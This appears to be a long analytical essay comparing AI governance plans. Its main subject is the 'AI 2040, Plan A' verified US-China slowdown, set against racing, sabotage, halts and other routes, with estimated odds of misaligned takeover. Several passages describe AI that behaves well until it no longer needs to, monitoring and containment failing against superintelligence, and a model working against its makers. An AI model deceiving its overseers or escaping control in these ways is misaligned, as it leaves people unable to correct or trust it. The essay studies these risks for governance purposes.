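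Under the first terms, each country declares its compute and everyone stops training new models. Companies can keep running the models they already have, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article on the plan. Governments can probably agree to stop all training much sooner than they could agree on which training is safe, and the pause gives them time to negotiate that.

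### Locating and checking the chips

Neither government trusts the other's declaration, so each needs a way to check it. New chips are the easier part to check. The two governments order chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors in the factories track the chips to their buyers.

Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. In its launch version, AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The owners move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where inspectors from the other country can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

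If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips, it would have about one hidden chip for every 66 declared ones. All new chips go to declared sites, so the hidden share would keep shrinking. Once declared compute had doubled three times, the hidden project would have about 1/525 as much. Kokotajlo concludes that a covert project couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

During the pause, inspectors also have to tell whether the declared chips are doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' questions, or training, which changes the model. One possible method is to log the chips' work and have an auditor repeat a random sample of it. If 1 per cent of the logged pieces of work are forbidden training, an auditor who repeats 500 pieces chosen at random has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of catching at least one of the forbidden ones. Auditors might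 therefore need to repeat very little of the work, provided the log is complete. A cheat could leave the forbidden work out of the log, so auditors would also need an independent measure of how busy the chips are.

Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The bigger problem is that the equipment isn't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's overview written with heavy use of AI, reported in December that nobody could deploy it yet. A treaty signed then would probably have meant shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the equipment was ready. That pause would be much more expensive than the one in the scenario, because customers would lose the AI services they already use.

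Even with better equipment, people would still have to decide what the evidence means. Suppose a monitor shows that a data centre has used 5 per cent more computing power than its owner declared. This could be a secret training run or bad bookkeeping, and officials who want to save the treaty have a motive to believe it was bookkeeping. Plan A is meant to reduce this problem by making companies publish their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work too. Outsiders could make the evidence harder to suppress, but a president could still refuse to act on it.

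Other critics fear that so much monitoring would lead to a surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that buy them have to register and accept inspections. The comparison is good as long as dangerous AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and not just ordinary computers.

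### The four principles of 2030

By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium, and its members can start to agree on how training should resume. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. Kokotajlo summarises the regime in four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible.

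To gain time, governments ban companies from letting automated research set off an intelligence explosion. AI still improves every year, but at a rate closer to its historical pace.

Under "total research transparency", companies publish their training methods, model designs, alignment techniques and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations stay private. Safety researchers can build on one another's work, and the public can see what values a company is trying to give its AI. Transparency also makes verification easier, because a company has fewer secrets for a foreign auditor to steal. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, states the main hope in the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

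Someone has to decide which research counts as scary. AI 2040, Plan A proposes that governments discuss any research that worries them and perhaps agree to ban it. A reader responding to Forethought wondered whether the US and China would settle such questions by "which president shouts louder". Under the proposal, both sides would know what they were arguing about, but they might not agree before the research was finished.

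AI spreads widely as a result of the other rules. If the leading companies can't race ahead and have to publish their methods, others will catch up. AI 2040 still advises against publishing the best models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Terrorists might use it to design biological weapons, and a covert project could use it to start an intelligence explosion.

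Publishing the methods is risky too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres wouldn't prevent this, and under Plan A the whole world could read about the algorithm. The commenter would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime, as governments have done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

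The project's side replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms. Most of the scenario's gains come from adding compute instead. They also argued that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, although they might accept such restrictions given enough political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that secrecy could wreck the treaty. If only the American and Chinese governments knew how to build superintelligence on a few chips, each could do it without the other finding out.

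Neither publication nor secrecy works well for a very efficient algorithm, because publication gives it to everybody and secrecy gives it to the two governments with the most compute to hide. One commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make a breakthrough on small machines less likely. However, a single such breakthrough would be enough to cause this problem, so Plan A depends partly on nobody making one before 2040.

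### Mutually assured compute destruction

After the deal, both countries keep building data centres, because they want more capable AI and will later need enormous amounts of compute for alignment research. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about five weeks if the extra compute made it ten times faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses this risk in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the situation to a city that halts a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of highly flammable wood to study the fire and guide it safely, though he admits that the analogy is flawed.

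The fourth principle, reversibility, is meant to address this danger. If the deal breaks down, the new compute must be removed so that the world returns to roughly where it was in 2029. One option is to give each country a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Another is to build those data centres where the rival could easily capture them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, and the host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy.

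If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Neither country would have to attack the other's territory, which would make a world war less likely. A government considering leaving the deal would also know that it would soon lose its own new compute. AI 2040 calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

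Even if it worked perfectly, the chip factories and everything researchers had learned since 2029 would survive, so a new race would probably still go faster than the old one. It might also fail if soldiers captured the chips before anyone destroyed them, or if a government hesitated because it hoped to rescue the deal. And a false alarm might destroy the compute during a dispute that diplomats could have settled.

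Larsen largely accepts the objection in the project's supplement on its assumptions. *A short summary* reports that he thinks building the new data centres is a good idea only if verification and compute destruction are both reliable and scaling quickly has large benefits, for example because covert projects are a serious threat. A commenter on the launch post prefers "Plan A*", a variant in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute, and algorithms improve more slowly as a result. This would leave much less compute available, but a larger share of progress would come from algorithms, which are harder to monitor.

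### Regulated scaling, 2030–2035

Once governments can check the data centres and have a way to undo the build-up, they can let training resume. The existing companies train new models in the monitored sites. Both governments set the same limit on the models' capabilities and raise it together. People everywhere can use the results. Other countries have little say over the rules but get access to the AI, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

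According to Kokotajlo's interview, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, after which governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping total compute and letting countries trade permits for it. Without a limit, growth could start another arms race. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by a factor of (2.5 / 2)^10, or about nine, in ten years. Governments also confine the fastest growth to special economic zones, where inspectors from all sides can look for weapons.

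By 2035, according to ITmedia, AI does about 85 per cent of all work. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs in 2036–37, and the population lives on a "citizen's dividend". Auctions of automation permits fund it, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. In the scenario's launch version, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. ITmedia gives about $1 million for 2035.

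These figures are hard to reconcile. With about 340 million Americans, a dividend of $1.6 million each would cost about $540 trillion a year, roughly seventeen times the size of the American economy in 2026. The economy would have to double more than four times before its entire output could cover the dividend, or about three and a half times with the lower figure. There is very little time for that if growth reaches 85 per cent only in 2032–33. The adjustment for falling prices may account for much of the gap, but it would be a mistake to treat the dividend as ordinary dollars.

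Many people will also doubt the growth rate. Rich economies usually grow by around 2 per cent a year, doubling in about 35 years, and even very clever machines need power stations, mines, building permits and customers. AI 2040 answers that the workforce no longer grows at a human pace. Its AI workers are cheaper and faster than people, their number doubles once or twice a year, and robots do the physical work. Kokotajlo accepts that society changes more slowly than the speed of AI thought would suggest, because people still think at human speed. He applies this to politics and culture, but it could also slow the economy wherever people have to approve a project or decide whether to buy something.

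The safety measures don't depend on growth this fast. If the economy grew by only 10 per cent a year, inspectors could still count chips, and the arms race in growth would matter less. But the politics would be harder. Alexander argues that Plan A can satisfy nearly everyone because AI produces such a huge surplus. A smaller surplus would leave governments with less to offer people who had lost their jobs, and less to keep other countries in the deal.

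American voters also have to keep supporting the deal through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. The authors assume that voters will, and suggest that AI forecasters will help by showing voters and politicians where each policy would lead. A biased AI forecaster could mislead them instead. *A short summary* says that transparency would make such biases harder to hide. That seems right for biases that developers put in deliberately, but it is less reassuring about biases they haven't noticed.

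### The pause at expert level, 2035–2039

In 2035 governments stop raising the ceiling. By then the best systems are what "AI 2040, Plan A" calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which roughly means that they outperform the best human experts but are not yet superintelligent. Without the ceiling, superintelligence would follow about two months later.

Plan A places the pause here because, it argues, people can still control AI at this level and get useful work from it, even if it isn't entirely trustworthy. Until the handoff, safety depends mainly on containment and monitoring, which Plan A says would probably fail against a superintelligence. Regulated scaling has produced systems that can do alignment research, and the monitored data centres provide a place to run them. The deal also removes the pressure to accept a bad result for fear that a rival is about to move ahead.

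The first task is to make these systems honest enough to help with the rest. Researchers study what happens inside them, improve their training data and redesign how they learn. Once people have good reason to trust the systems, they can put vast numbers of them to work on a method that is safe for superintelligence. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, which would fit 100 billion years of thought into one year. He doubts that human researchers alone would finish in ten years, but finds it plausible that these systems could finish in a few.

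The comparison with human years probably makes the plan look better than it is, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A new training method might take three months to try out, and even a billion researchers couldn't learn the result sooner. If they needed twelve trials, each depending on the one before, the work would take three years however fast they thought. That would still fit into the pause, but thirty trials would not.

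A more serious problem is that alignment can fail without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo points out that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer needs to. *A short summary* reports that the authors worry most about a harmful design that gets through all the safeguards. Their remedy is more time. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, governments can extend the pause indefinitely, although the treaty may not last that long. But extra time helps only if people know they haven't solved the problem. If they wrongly believed they had, they would end the pause on schedule.

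### The handoff in 2040

In 2040 governments decide that the AI systems are fully aligned and give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still run the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions. If a leader attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

AI 2040 argues for this because, by then, people have become one of the main remaining dangers. A human government could break the treaty, start a war or build a dangerous AI in secret. An aligned AI with control over the relevant weapons and infrastructure could prevent all of these, so the deal would no longer depend on every future president and Chinese leader choosing to keep it. The countries wouldn't have to agree on a single set of values first, because each could give its AI its own values, or leave the choice to companies and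 individuals, and the AI systems would bargain over any conflicts.

In the story, the AI systems begin the final advance to superintelligence soon after taking over. Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative. They are supposed to wait until they have a method that will also work for superintelligence, which is a higher standard than the one they had to meet. If they say this will take until 2100, he thinks people should give them until then.

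Governments could reverse the earlier stages by lowering the ceiling or destroying data centres, but nobody can undo the handoff, so it seems sensible to hand over as little as possible at first. For example, an AI that could only veto a nuclear launch would reduce one large risk without gaining control of the army or the police. Even then, people would have to be sure that it couldn't use the veto to demand more power.

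### Starting with American rules

By the time of his interview, Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Analysts in the scenario warn that China would take advantage of this, but Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A president could then act without waiting for a treaty.

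If he is wrong about China, this could make the later treaty harder to get. In the scenario, China agrees partly because it is behind. If it caught up while American companies were slowing down, an enforced tie would be less attractive to it. American regulators would therefore need to watch how much Chinese companies still depended on American research, and be ready to change course.

According to the interview, the United States could do several things now, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting how much compute companies use for research. One possible rule would require a company to use 80 per cent of its compute to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. To enforce it, somebody would have to know how the company uses its chips.

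In November, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposed starting with that information. AI companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, for safety research and for customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off needs such checks, because a company could otherwise break the limit on chips nobody is monitoring. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally.

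These reports would let a company that chose to slow down prove that it had, though they wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves. They would also give American auditors practice at the checks that a treaty with China would need, at a stage when mistakes would do much less harm.

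## Other routes and how they compare

Plan A depends on an American president willing to give up a lead and a Chinese government willing to open its data centres. The rival routes are meant to work without one or both of these, or require something stricter. They also start from different fears, so somebody who worries most about Chinese domination will rank them differently from somebody who worries most about AI that nobody can control, even if the two agree on what each route would lead to.

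Four of the other routes come from AI 2040 itself. Instead of Plan A, the president in the scenario could choose in 2029 to sabotage China (Plan B), use part of a lead to work on safety (Plan C), race (Plan D) or stop (Plan S). *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes how each plan unfolds.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen 2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, which makes the comparison lopsided. Plan A relies on verification equipment that did not exist, and this was discovered only when the scenario had to include a date for the equipment. The rivals may have equally serious problems that nobody has found yet.

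### Racing, with or without a playbook

Plan D is roughly what happens if nobody chooses anything else. The president promises light regulation, and the companies carry on. Early in 2030 the leading company automates programming, and its software research goes five times as fast as today. By the middle of the year it goes 25 times as fast, and by the end of the year 250 and then 2,000 times. Superintelligence arrives early in 2031. The companies spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety throughout. (The project calls anything below that Plan E.)

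The best argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever happens, so it had better be somebody decent. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind each see themselves as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or one another. If the race can't be stopped, the argument is hard to answer. Racing also brings the benefits of AI sooner and needs no treaty.

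Plan D's weakest step comes in the second half of 2030, when people have to keep control of systems that are improving faster than anyone can study them. The project mostly expects them to fail. Even if they succeed, a handful of people, or perhaps one, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Because other countries could see this coming, the project also warns that Plan D could start a world war.

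Karnofsky is less gloomy about a world without a grand plan. In 2023 he offered a "playbook" instead. He says a plan is for people who will almost certainly fail unless several unusual things go right, while a playbook is for people who might succeed or fail anyway and want better odds. His playbook has four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful, careful AI company, and information security.

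Each of these measures would help a little on its own, and none requires waiting for the Chinese government. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and each measure removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The four together would reduce it to about 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.8^4).

That sum assumes the measures work independently, which is the weak point of the playbook. If alignment research fails, a standards body won't know what to require, and the careful company won't know which risks to guard against. Good security would still keep thieves from stealing a misaligned model, but it wouldn't protect people from harm the model itself causes.

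Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, drew up an earlier list of lettered plans in 2025, sorted by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. The top plan is an international agreement that provides about ten years of extra time. One near the bottom is for a case where the leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, but ten to thirty of its employees do. This order helps because most people can't choose how much political will there is. A safety team of twenty in a company that is racing gains little from designing a treaty, and might do better to look for modest precautions that its managers would accept.

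### Spending a lead on safety

In Plan C, the leading company uses some of its lead over competitors to make its AI safer. In AI 2040's version, the president spends a year talking to chief executives and foreign governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push hard for a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion. The deal fails because China insists on checking American compliance and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

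The leading company then grudgingly pauses just before fully automating its research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies tell the president that they could devote 20 per cent of their compute to safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China, and the research resumes.

Plan C is attractive because few people have to agree to it. One board of directors could adopt it without Congress or any foreign government. But the directors would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping, and they may not have much of a lead to give up. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article on the plan, recounts a show of hands that Kokotajlo held at a talk attended by about a hundred people, some 40 per cent of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much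 of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were that it would be about three months ahead and would give up about a third of that lead.

That makes one month, which is also the shortest slowdown that counts as Plan C in the project's comparison. If AI made safety research 25 times as fast, a month would be enough for about two years of work at today's pace. But people would have to trust the AI systems doing the work, and some experiments take longer than a month however capable the researcher is. The project also thinks the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

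Estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C vary widely. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. They wrote a scenario together and presumably know one another's arguments well, so more discussion probably wouldn't bring them much closer to agreement.

A variant called Plan C+ has the government impose the slowdown on every American company for at least two months. A careful company would then no longer lose out to a careless American rival. In August 2026 the project suggested rules that might achieve this, including one that would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI could then build better AI at most once every nine months, however good the models were.

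On 30 September Kokotajlo proposed a stricter cap on research compute to a Senate subcommittee than he had in his interview. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to around 10 per cent.

C+ has no control over China. Chinese companies would slow down too if they depend on American research as heavily as Kokotajlo believes. Otherwise, the slowdown can last only as long as America's lead.

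### Sabotage and deterrence

Plan B tries to lengthen the lead. The president merges the main American AI companies into a single project under presidential control and invites other countries to join a coalition that gives those that follow its rules access to the best AI. Countries that refuse become adversaries. The United States then sabotages Chinese AI, first with cyberattacks and later with physical attacks, and uses the time gained for safety work.

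Lifland thinks Plan B could stretch the most dangerous period to about two years with cyberattacks and interference in supply chains, or three with physical sabotage. Racing would make it about one year. Plan B requires no cooperation from China, which will appeal to anyone who thinks China would never keep a treaty.

But China can sabotage America as well. By 2031 in the story, the president is under pressure either to hand power to AI systems nobody fully trusts or to escalate towards war. The authors admit to "complicated feelings" about the plan, and they seem to worry most that a government would carry out the sabotage without slowing down afterwards. Sabotage is more popular than slowing down with people who want to beat China. A government that only carried out the sabotage would face all the dangers of Plan D, with power in fewer hands and a conflict already under way.

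In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang start from similar facts but hope the threat of sabotage will be enough. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each great power spies on the others' AI projects. If one seems about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Because every power expects this response, none tries to gain such an advantage.

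The best argument for this idea is that governments may well behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. A state that expects to be dominated forever has a strong reason to interfere, and it can do so without trusting anyone.

A government would find it hard to know when to attack. Radar detects a nuclear missile within minutes. On Plan D's timetable, a company's research speedup grows from 25-fold to 2,000-fold in about half a year, yet its building might look much the same from outside. A government that attacks too early could start a war over ordinary research. If it attacks too late, the company may already have copied the model to other sites, and destroying the data centre would achieve nothing.

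Deterrence also delays superintelligence without helping anyone work out how to make it safe. A country that expects attacks on its data centres will want to hide its work, including its safety research. The threat of attack seems to work better as part of an agreement. Under Plan A, both countries know in advance which data centres they would lose, and neither would have to strike the other's home territory.

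### Stopping, or stopping short

In Plan S, a president first declares that nobody should build "god", and China agrees. Inspectors find most of the world's AI chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and governments ban research into better algorithms. Companies continue to sell their existing models, and people can use them about twice as much as before because no chips are being used for training. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99 per cent of AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Secret projects keep appearing, but AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, talented people leave the field, and progress is at least ten times slower.

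The authors like Plan S and say it might be better than their own Plan A. It is much simpler to run because officials only have to find out whether a training run is taking place. Under Plan A, they have to decide whether a proposed run is safe, which nobody really knows how to do. Well-meaning regulators who don't understand AI would therefore have fewer opportunities to make mistakes under Plan S.

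The authors still prefer Plan A because they doubt that a halt would last. They think the halt would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have spent that decade studying models from 2029, so they would probably know less about dangerous systems than they would under Plan A.

In 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed halting dangerous AI development in two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the team's term for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop this development, and then agree to use it.

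The order matters because a government can want a switch before it wants to use it. An official who puts the danger at 5 per cent might refuse to halt anything and still pay to find out where the chips are. Plan A would also need much of the same equipment, so supporters of the two plans could work together for several years before they had to disagree. The weak step is deciding to use the switch, because leaders will disagree about whether things are bad enough. If nobody uses it, the world is left in Plan D.

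Some readers of AI 2040 wanted to go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that make the chips, which would make a race much harder to restart. The reply from the AI 2040 side was that this might also make cheating more rewarding. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips falls further behind the lawful projects every year. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, the same project would have no competition and could reach superintelligence alone after ten years of improving its algorithms. A stricter halt therefore requires better inspectors to catch such projects.

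Aguirre, whose case for a ban came up among the endpoints, would forbid much less. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, because it has only the first of these. Companies would have to account for the compute they use, and governments would cap how much anyone could use to train or run a single system. The maker of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence. This would give companies good reason to build powerful tools without autonomy.

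This should be easier to sustain than a complete halt, because people would keep getting better medicines and software and would have less reason to vote against it. Keeping tools separate from agents is the hard part. A programmer can turn a general model into an agent by giving it a goal, some software to operate and permission to keep going. This takes little extra compute, so the caps won't prevent it. Coding agents spread quickly in 2026 because customers wanted the combination that Aguirre wants to discourage.

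### Improving institutions first

Other writers think the main problem is how badly people make decisions together. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes a hopeful path in which the tools people use to share information, bargain and coordinate steadily improve, so no single treaty or election has to go right. One could imagine it starting with AI that checks public claims, so that a minister and a company argue about the same facts. Negotiators might then use AI to search for terms that both sides prefer to no deal, and later to check that both sides keep them.

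Better tools of this kind would help almost every other route. Plan C fails in the story because two governments can't find a form of inspection that both will accept, and a good enough bargaining tool might have found one. But companies racing to build AI can use the same tools to coordinate their lobbying, and AI that explains the evidence well can also explain it misleadingly. So the improvement has to favour honest users, and it has to come before about 2030 if the AI Futures Project is right about dates.

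The historian Michael Bess proposes a much slower route. His "smart path to 2100" involves decades of reform, in which countries build on their existing alliances and treaties and gradually give international bodies more authority over shared dangers, including climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The best argument for this route is that the institutions would still be there for the next danger, whereas a treaty about chips does nothing about engineered viruses. European countries have also shown that old enemies can pool some of their powers without being conquered, although it took them half a century.

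If companies build smarter-than-human AI within ten years, it will arrive long before Bess's reforms do. His path makes most sense if AI develops slowly, or alongside a halt. A halt would give the reforms time, and they might keep it from collapsing.

### What the authors of AI 2040 think the odds are

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to AI 2040. Hamamoto reproduces his estimates, which assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The "dangerous period" runs from AI that can automate programming to AI that could take over the world. The last column instead gives the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan actually happening.

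| Plan | Dangerous period | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | about 2 years (cyber) or 3 (physical) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
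| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S isn't in the table. The authors count it under "other" when they give their odds.

These figures are judgements, not measurements, and they come from people who had just spent a long time writing one of the plans. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Some of his confidence comes from the resources safety researchers would have. He estimates that they would have the equivalent of 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips running for a year under Plan A, and 500,000 under Plan D. They would put in a million researcher-years of work under Plan A, and 200 under Plan D. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a hundred, Plan A would still provide far more of both.

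Avoiding takeover doesn't guarantee a great future, since people could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictator. Under Plan A, 58 per cent of the futures without a takeover are great (42 out of 72), compared with 40 per cent under Plan D, the racing scenario (10 out of 25). If Plan D avoided takeover as often as Plan A but was otherwise unchanged, it would have a 29 per cent chance of a great future. So about 19 points of the 32-point difference in the chance of a great future come from keeping control of AI. The other 13 come from what people do with it afterwards, which in practice probably means how many people get a say.

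The table can also give a rough value for political work. Suppose that a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and racing one point less likely. The chance of a great future goes up by

0.01 × (42 − 10) = 0.32 percentage points

or about one chance in 310. That is a lot for one campaign, if the estimates are anywhere near right.

It assumes, however, that a Plan A brought about by the campaign would go as well as any other. Lifland's 42 per cent is a median over different ways of carrying out the plan, so it already allows for some bad ones. But a government that adopts the plan reluctantly, after years of lobbying, may carry it out worse than one that was keen. Suppose half of the extra attempts the campaign produces end in a deal that soon collapses and restarts the race at a higher speed, with only a 5 per cent chance of a great future. The average chance of a great future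 across these attempts is then 23.5 per cent, and the gain from the campaign drops to 0.135 points. The gain disappears if fewer than about one in seven of these attempts works.

The point of probability that the campaign adds to Plan A might also come from a different plan. If the government would otherwise have chosen domestic regulation, the gain is only 0.17 points. The campaign could lead to Plan B instead, because voters who come to fear superintelligence may fear a Chinese one most.

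Getting from racing to domestic regulation is worth 0.15 points, a little under half as much as getting to Plan A. If a campaigner could raise the odds of C+ by more than about twice as much as the odds of Plan A, they should work on C+. That seems quite possible, since C+ needs only one government. Working on C+ also fits the project's shift since July towards starting with American rules, which need not rule out a treaty later.

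### What the choice depends on

The authors' estimates of Plan A's chance of avoiding takeover range only from 70 to 81 per cent. They disagree much more about racing, which Kokotajlo gives a 10 per cent chance and Greenblatt 55. Choosing Plan A over racing therefore improves the odds by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt, probably because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone who thought it was easier still, and gave racing a 90 per cent chance, would see little reason to give up a lead over China. If alignment is so hard that ten years of work by excellent AI systems wouldn't solve it, Plan A would mostly delay the disaster, and a halt looks better.

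Treaties break down, and the choice between Plan A and a halt depends a lot on when they do. Someone from the project has put the chance that Plan A's deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at around 50 per cent, and the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts unnoticed by then at only about 10 per cent. Even if a deal that held always prevented a takeover, a deal that failed would have to prevent one 44 per cent of the time to reach Lifland's average of 72 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different exercises. But in Lifland's table, racing from the start prevents a takeover just 25 per cent of the time, so he must think that a broken agreement leaves the world much safer than no agreement, presumably because of the safety research people would have done in the meantime. Davidson's worry about dry tinder suggests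 the opposite, since the race would restart with far more compute. If Davidson is right, the breakdown of a halt that adds no new data centres would be less dangerous than the breakdown of Plan A.

The speed of AI progress determines which routes are available. If superintelligence is thirty years away, Bess's reforms could be well advanced by then, and Karnofsky's playbook would have time to work. If AI companies automate their research by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date, nobody will have reformed the United Nations, and the inspection equipment may not be ready either. The choice would then be mostly between Plans C and D, unless governments were willing to switch off data centres without that equipment. People who prefer slow routes therefore have a good reason to support cheap preparations for a fast one.

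The last disagreement is about who should hold power at the end, and more alignment research won't resolve it. Racing gives power to whoever runs the winning company. Plan B gives it to the American president, and a halt gives a great deal of it to the people who command the inspectors. Plan A spreads it over many countries and companies for ten years, then permanently hands much of it to AI systems.

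Many people in the industry say they don't want that handover. *Being Against Handoverism* mentions Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who thinks people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI, as long as the trustworthy systems stay ahead of the others. But this would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. According to the post, every alternative to handing over power is unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence. Anyone who accepts that, and doesn't trust chief executives, presidents or AI systems with permanent power, ends up supporting some kind of halt, even if they think alignment is fairly easy.

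## The milestones a credible path must pass

Rival routes often have the same early requirements. Plan A and a permanent halt both require finding the world's AI chips, and a company that wins the race still has to work out whether it can trust its own AI. A milestone here is a condition that must hold before anyone can safely take the later steps, rather than an event such as signing a treaty. Two countries that sign a treaty reach the milestone only when each can tell whether the other is complying, which might take years or never happen.

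### Where the milestones come from

One way to find the milestones is to ask what a path would need to survive each danger it faces. Kokotajlo's list of five dangers is a good start. Guarding against misuse by terrorists requires models that thieves can't steal and criminals can't easily exploit. Coping with mass unemployment requires other sources of income and influence for people whose work nobody needs. A war over AI is less likely if rivals can check each other's restraint. Preventing concentration of power requires limits on what any company, leader or state can do with AI. Avoiding loss of control requires good evidence about an AI system before people give it more power. To deal with any of these dangers, a government must also be able to see it and have the means to stop it.

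| Milestone | Failure it prevents | Routes that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can see what frontier developers are doing | Officials learn of a dangerous system only after it does damage | All |
| Someone has the authority and means to stop dangerous development | Everybody sees the danger and nobody can act | All |
| Rivals can verify each other's restraint | Each side assumes the other is cheating, and races | Plan A, a halt and other treaties |
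| Models and dangerous capabilities are secure | A rival steals the best model, or criminals use it | All |
| Evidence is good enough to trust AI with more power | People hand control to a system that was only behaving well for now | All except a permanent halt |
| Nobody can use AI to seize control | Permanent dictatorship | All |
| People keep income and political influence | Most people depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the AI | All in which AI takes over most work |

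The last column shows what a route needs to end well, which may be more than its supporters plan for. For example, a government that races has no treaty to verify, but it may discover partway through that the leading model is working against its makers. It will then need to have been monitoring the model already and be able to stop.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), reaches a similar list from a simpler model, in which a developer aims to keep the most powerful system it has built below the most powerful one it could build safely. Safety research raises that limit, risk evaluation shows where it is, and "capability restraint" keeps developers from crossing it. He compares this to exploring a dark cave coated in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control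 to stand still until the way is clear.

Carlsmith also separates how hard the technical problem is, which people can't change, from how well civilisation responds to it. The chance of avoiding failure is then

P(success) = Σ P(problem *i*) × P(success | problem *i*)

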